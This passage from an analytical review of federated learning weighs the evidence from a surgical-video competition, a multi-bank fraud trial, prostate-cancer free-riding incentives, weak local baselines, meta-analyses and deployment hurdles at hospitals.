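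*Federated Learning for Surgical Vision in Appendicitis Classification* (Kirchner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that had a similar result. Teams wrote software to grade the severity of appendicitis from 0 to 5, using real surgical videos from four German hospitals in a simulated network. The teams could see only a quarter of the training data. The organisers trained the submitted software on 153 videos from three hospitals and tested it on 29 from the fourth, so the test labels stayed private.

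The average F1 score across grades at the fourth hospital was only 26% even when all the training videos were pooled, and decentralised training lowered it further. Without the pooled result, the organisers could easily have blamed federated learning for the whole failure. Kirchner and colleagues also found that simply retraining the shared model on one hospital's videos could ruin it if that hospital had few examples of some grades.

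### Fraud detection at 13 banks

Evidence from banking is more limited. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran a trial with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, using ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known fraud as a model trained on one institution's data.

Swift's announcement does not define "effective" or give a false-alarm rate. Suppose one bank's model caught 30% of fraud by flagging one payment in 1,000, and the shared model caught 60% by flagging one in 100. The shared model would catch twice as much fraud but give investigators ten times as many payments to check. The result also covers only known fraud, but criminals change their methods.

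With artificial transactions, the gain from training together depends on how the designers distribute fraud among the banks. If each bank sees only some types of fraud, as in Roth and colleagues' simulation, a bank that trains alone is bound to miss the other types. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions, which would be a much better test.

### Contributing, free-riding or training alone

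Even when a shared model is useful, an institution may be better off letting others train it. Kazlouski and colleagues studied this choice, starting with 14 public prostate cancer datasets from ten countries. They excluded two whose patients were unsuitable and merged two from the same Korean hospital, which left 11 participants with 133 to 1,640 patients each.

The model was a logistic regression with nine parameters. It used age, prostate volume, a blood test and an MRI score to predict whether a biopsy would find significant cancer. A good prediction could spare some men a biopsy, which can cause bleeding and severe infection. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for each hospital's own patients, over 10,000 random divisions of the data.

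| Option | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Train alone | 0.840 |
| Contribute to the federated model | 0.842 |
| Use the federated model without contributing | 0.839 |
| Pool all records | 0.847 |

The first three options were nearly equal on average, but the best choice depended on how many records a hospital had. With few records, a hospital did about as well by free-riding as by contributing, because its records hardly changed the shared model. At about 250 records, contributing became noticeably better than free-riding, but the hospital's own model was better than either. A hospital that cared only about its own patients would therefore rarely have a reason to contribute, whatever its size.

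A hospital that free-rides, using the shared model without helping to train it, avoids the cost of running the training and the privacy risk of sending updates. If every hospital did this, there would be no shared model to use. One US hospital got a better model when it stayed out, with a ROC-AUC of 0.844, than when it contributed, though Kazlouski and colleagues suspect a problem with the hospital's data.

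Large hospitals may still value a model that works elsewhere. On other hospitals' patients, the free-rider's model beat local models by an average of 0.041. This would matter to a hospital about to open a clinic or expecting its mix of patients to change.

The figure of 250 records applies to this model and task, and would probably be higher for models with more parameters. Burkhart and colleagues' much larger network needed around 3,000 examples, and nearly all the INTERVAL centres gained from joint training even though they averaged about 2,200 samples. The results may also differ because Kazlouski and colleagues used plain FedAvg, which gives every hospital the same compromise model, while each INTERVAL centre kept a personalised one. Personalisation might have removed the large hospitals' losses, and so their reason to leave.

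Kazlouski and colleagues suggest that a few large hospitals could maintain a shared model alongside their own and give or sell it to smaller ones. FL-Net instead lets participants agree to keep the finished model to themselves. That prevents free-riding but also excludes small hospitals that need the model most and have the least to contribute. Süwer and colleagues expect institutions to join only if the benefits exceed the costs. Their proposals include funding for local computers, payment for preparing data and clear rights to the results.

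### Weak baselines and unpublished failures

Some of the largest reported gains come from comparisons with poor local models. Soltan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network, which had the following ROC-AUCs.

| | Local | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, logistic regression | 0.685 | 0.829 |
| Oxford, neural network | 0.574 | 0.872 |
| Portsmouth, logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.865 |
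| Portsmouth, neural network | 0.622 | 0.876 |

They emphasise the neural network's average gain of 0.276. But at both hospitals the local neural network was about 0.11 worse than a logistic regression trained on the same records, so neither hospital should have chosen it. Comparing each hospital's best local model with its best federated one reduces the gains to 0.187 and 0.145.

Even these gains may be partly due to longer training, which each hospital could have done alone. The comparison used local models from before federation, when the neural network had made up to 50 passes over the local records. Federated training then allowed up to 50 more passes in each of 150 rounds.

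Across the medical literature, joint training usually produces more accurate models than local training. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,149 comparisons from 160 articles on federated learning and related methods. Joint training had higher accuracy than local training in 83% of the comparisons. Pooled training had higher accuracy than joint training in 78%, but a higher ROC-AUC in only 51%. This difference may be because federated models often rank patients about as well as pooled ones but have less suitable thresholds, as seems to have happened in Amsterdam.

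These percentages count every win equally, whatever its margin. The comparisons are also not independent, since each article contributed about 50 of them on average. When both pooled and joint training scored at least 0.80, the level Diniz and colleagues treat as clinically acceptable, the median advantage of pooling was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

Ankolekar, Boie and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing breast, lung and prostate cancer research with federated learning*, report that federated learning outperformed centralised training in 15 of 25 cancer studies. These 15 studies are weak evidence that federated training can beat pooled training, because the review included baselines taken from other publications, and some of the successes it describes are improvements over models trained at a single institution. A win over pooled training would be surprising, since pooling uses the same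 records and has no drift.

Publication bias probably inflates the reported benefits further. Researchers who propose a new method have an incentive to report the datasets on which it works, and a hospital that leaves a federation after a disappointing trial may publish nothing. The prostate and intensive-care studies are valuable partly because they report that many participants gained little or nothing.

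### From simulation to deployment

Few federated models have reached practical use. Süwer and colleagues cite a review of 612 healthcare studies, of which 5.2% involved real-life clinical applications. That review dates from early 2024, so the share may have changed since.

Studies with real data also often leave out important tests. Of the 22 studies in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, a 2026 review, nine used data from several real institutions. Only six tested the model at an institution left out of training or on other external data. Only two fully reported calibration (whether, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk fall ill).

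Simulations leave out much of the work of running a federation. Before Burkhart and colleagues could train anything, experts had to convert all three health systems' records to a common format. Hospitals also need approval for each study, and their networks often block incoming connections. The platform that Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues built avoids the need for incoming connections by having each hospital's computer start every exchange. It also checks permissions in every round, so a hospital whose ethics approval expires during training drops out automatically.

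Most research on new methods leaves out such controls. The same group had earlier reviewed 89 methods in *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare*, and 87 of them had no way to verify that a computer joining the training belonged to an authorised institution.

Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues installed their platform at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. In a separate test, the platform correctly handled all 47 access requests, including attempts to get around the rules. But the five institutions had not trained a model together, because they were still waiting for approvals. The INTERVAL gains come from the simulation, so the installation is evidence that the controls can work in hospitals, but it doesn't show that these hospitals would get better models.

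FL-Net is at a similar stage. Süwer and colleagues are installing it at ten hospitals in nine countries, with data on 800,000 patients. Those hospitals will have to handle differences in computers, connection speeds and security rules that did not affect the 50 simulated sites, which all ran on a single server.
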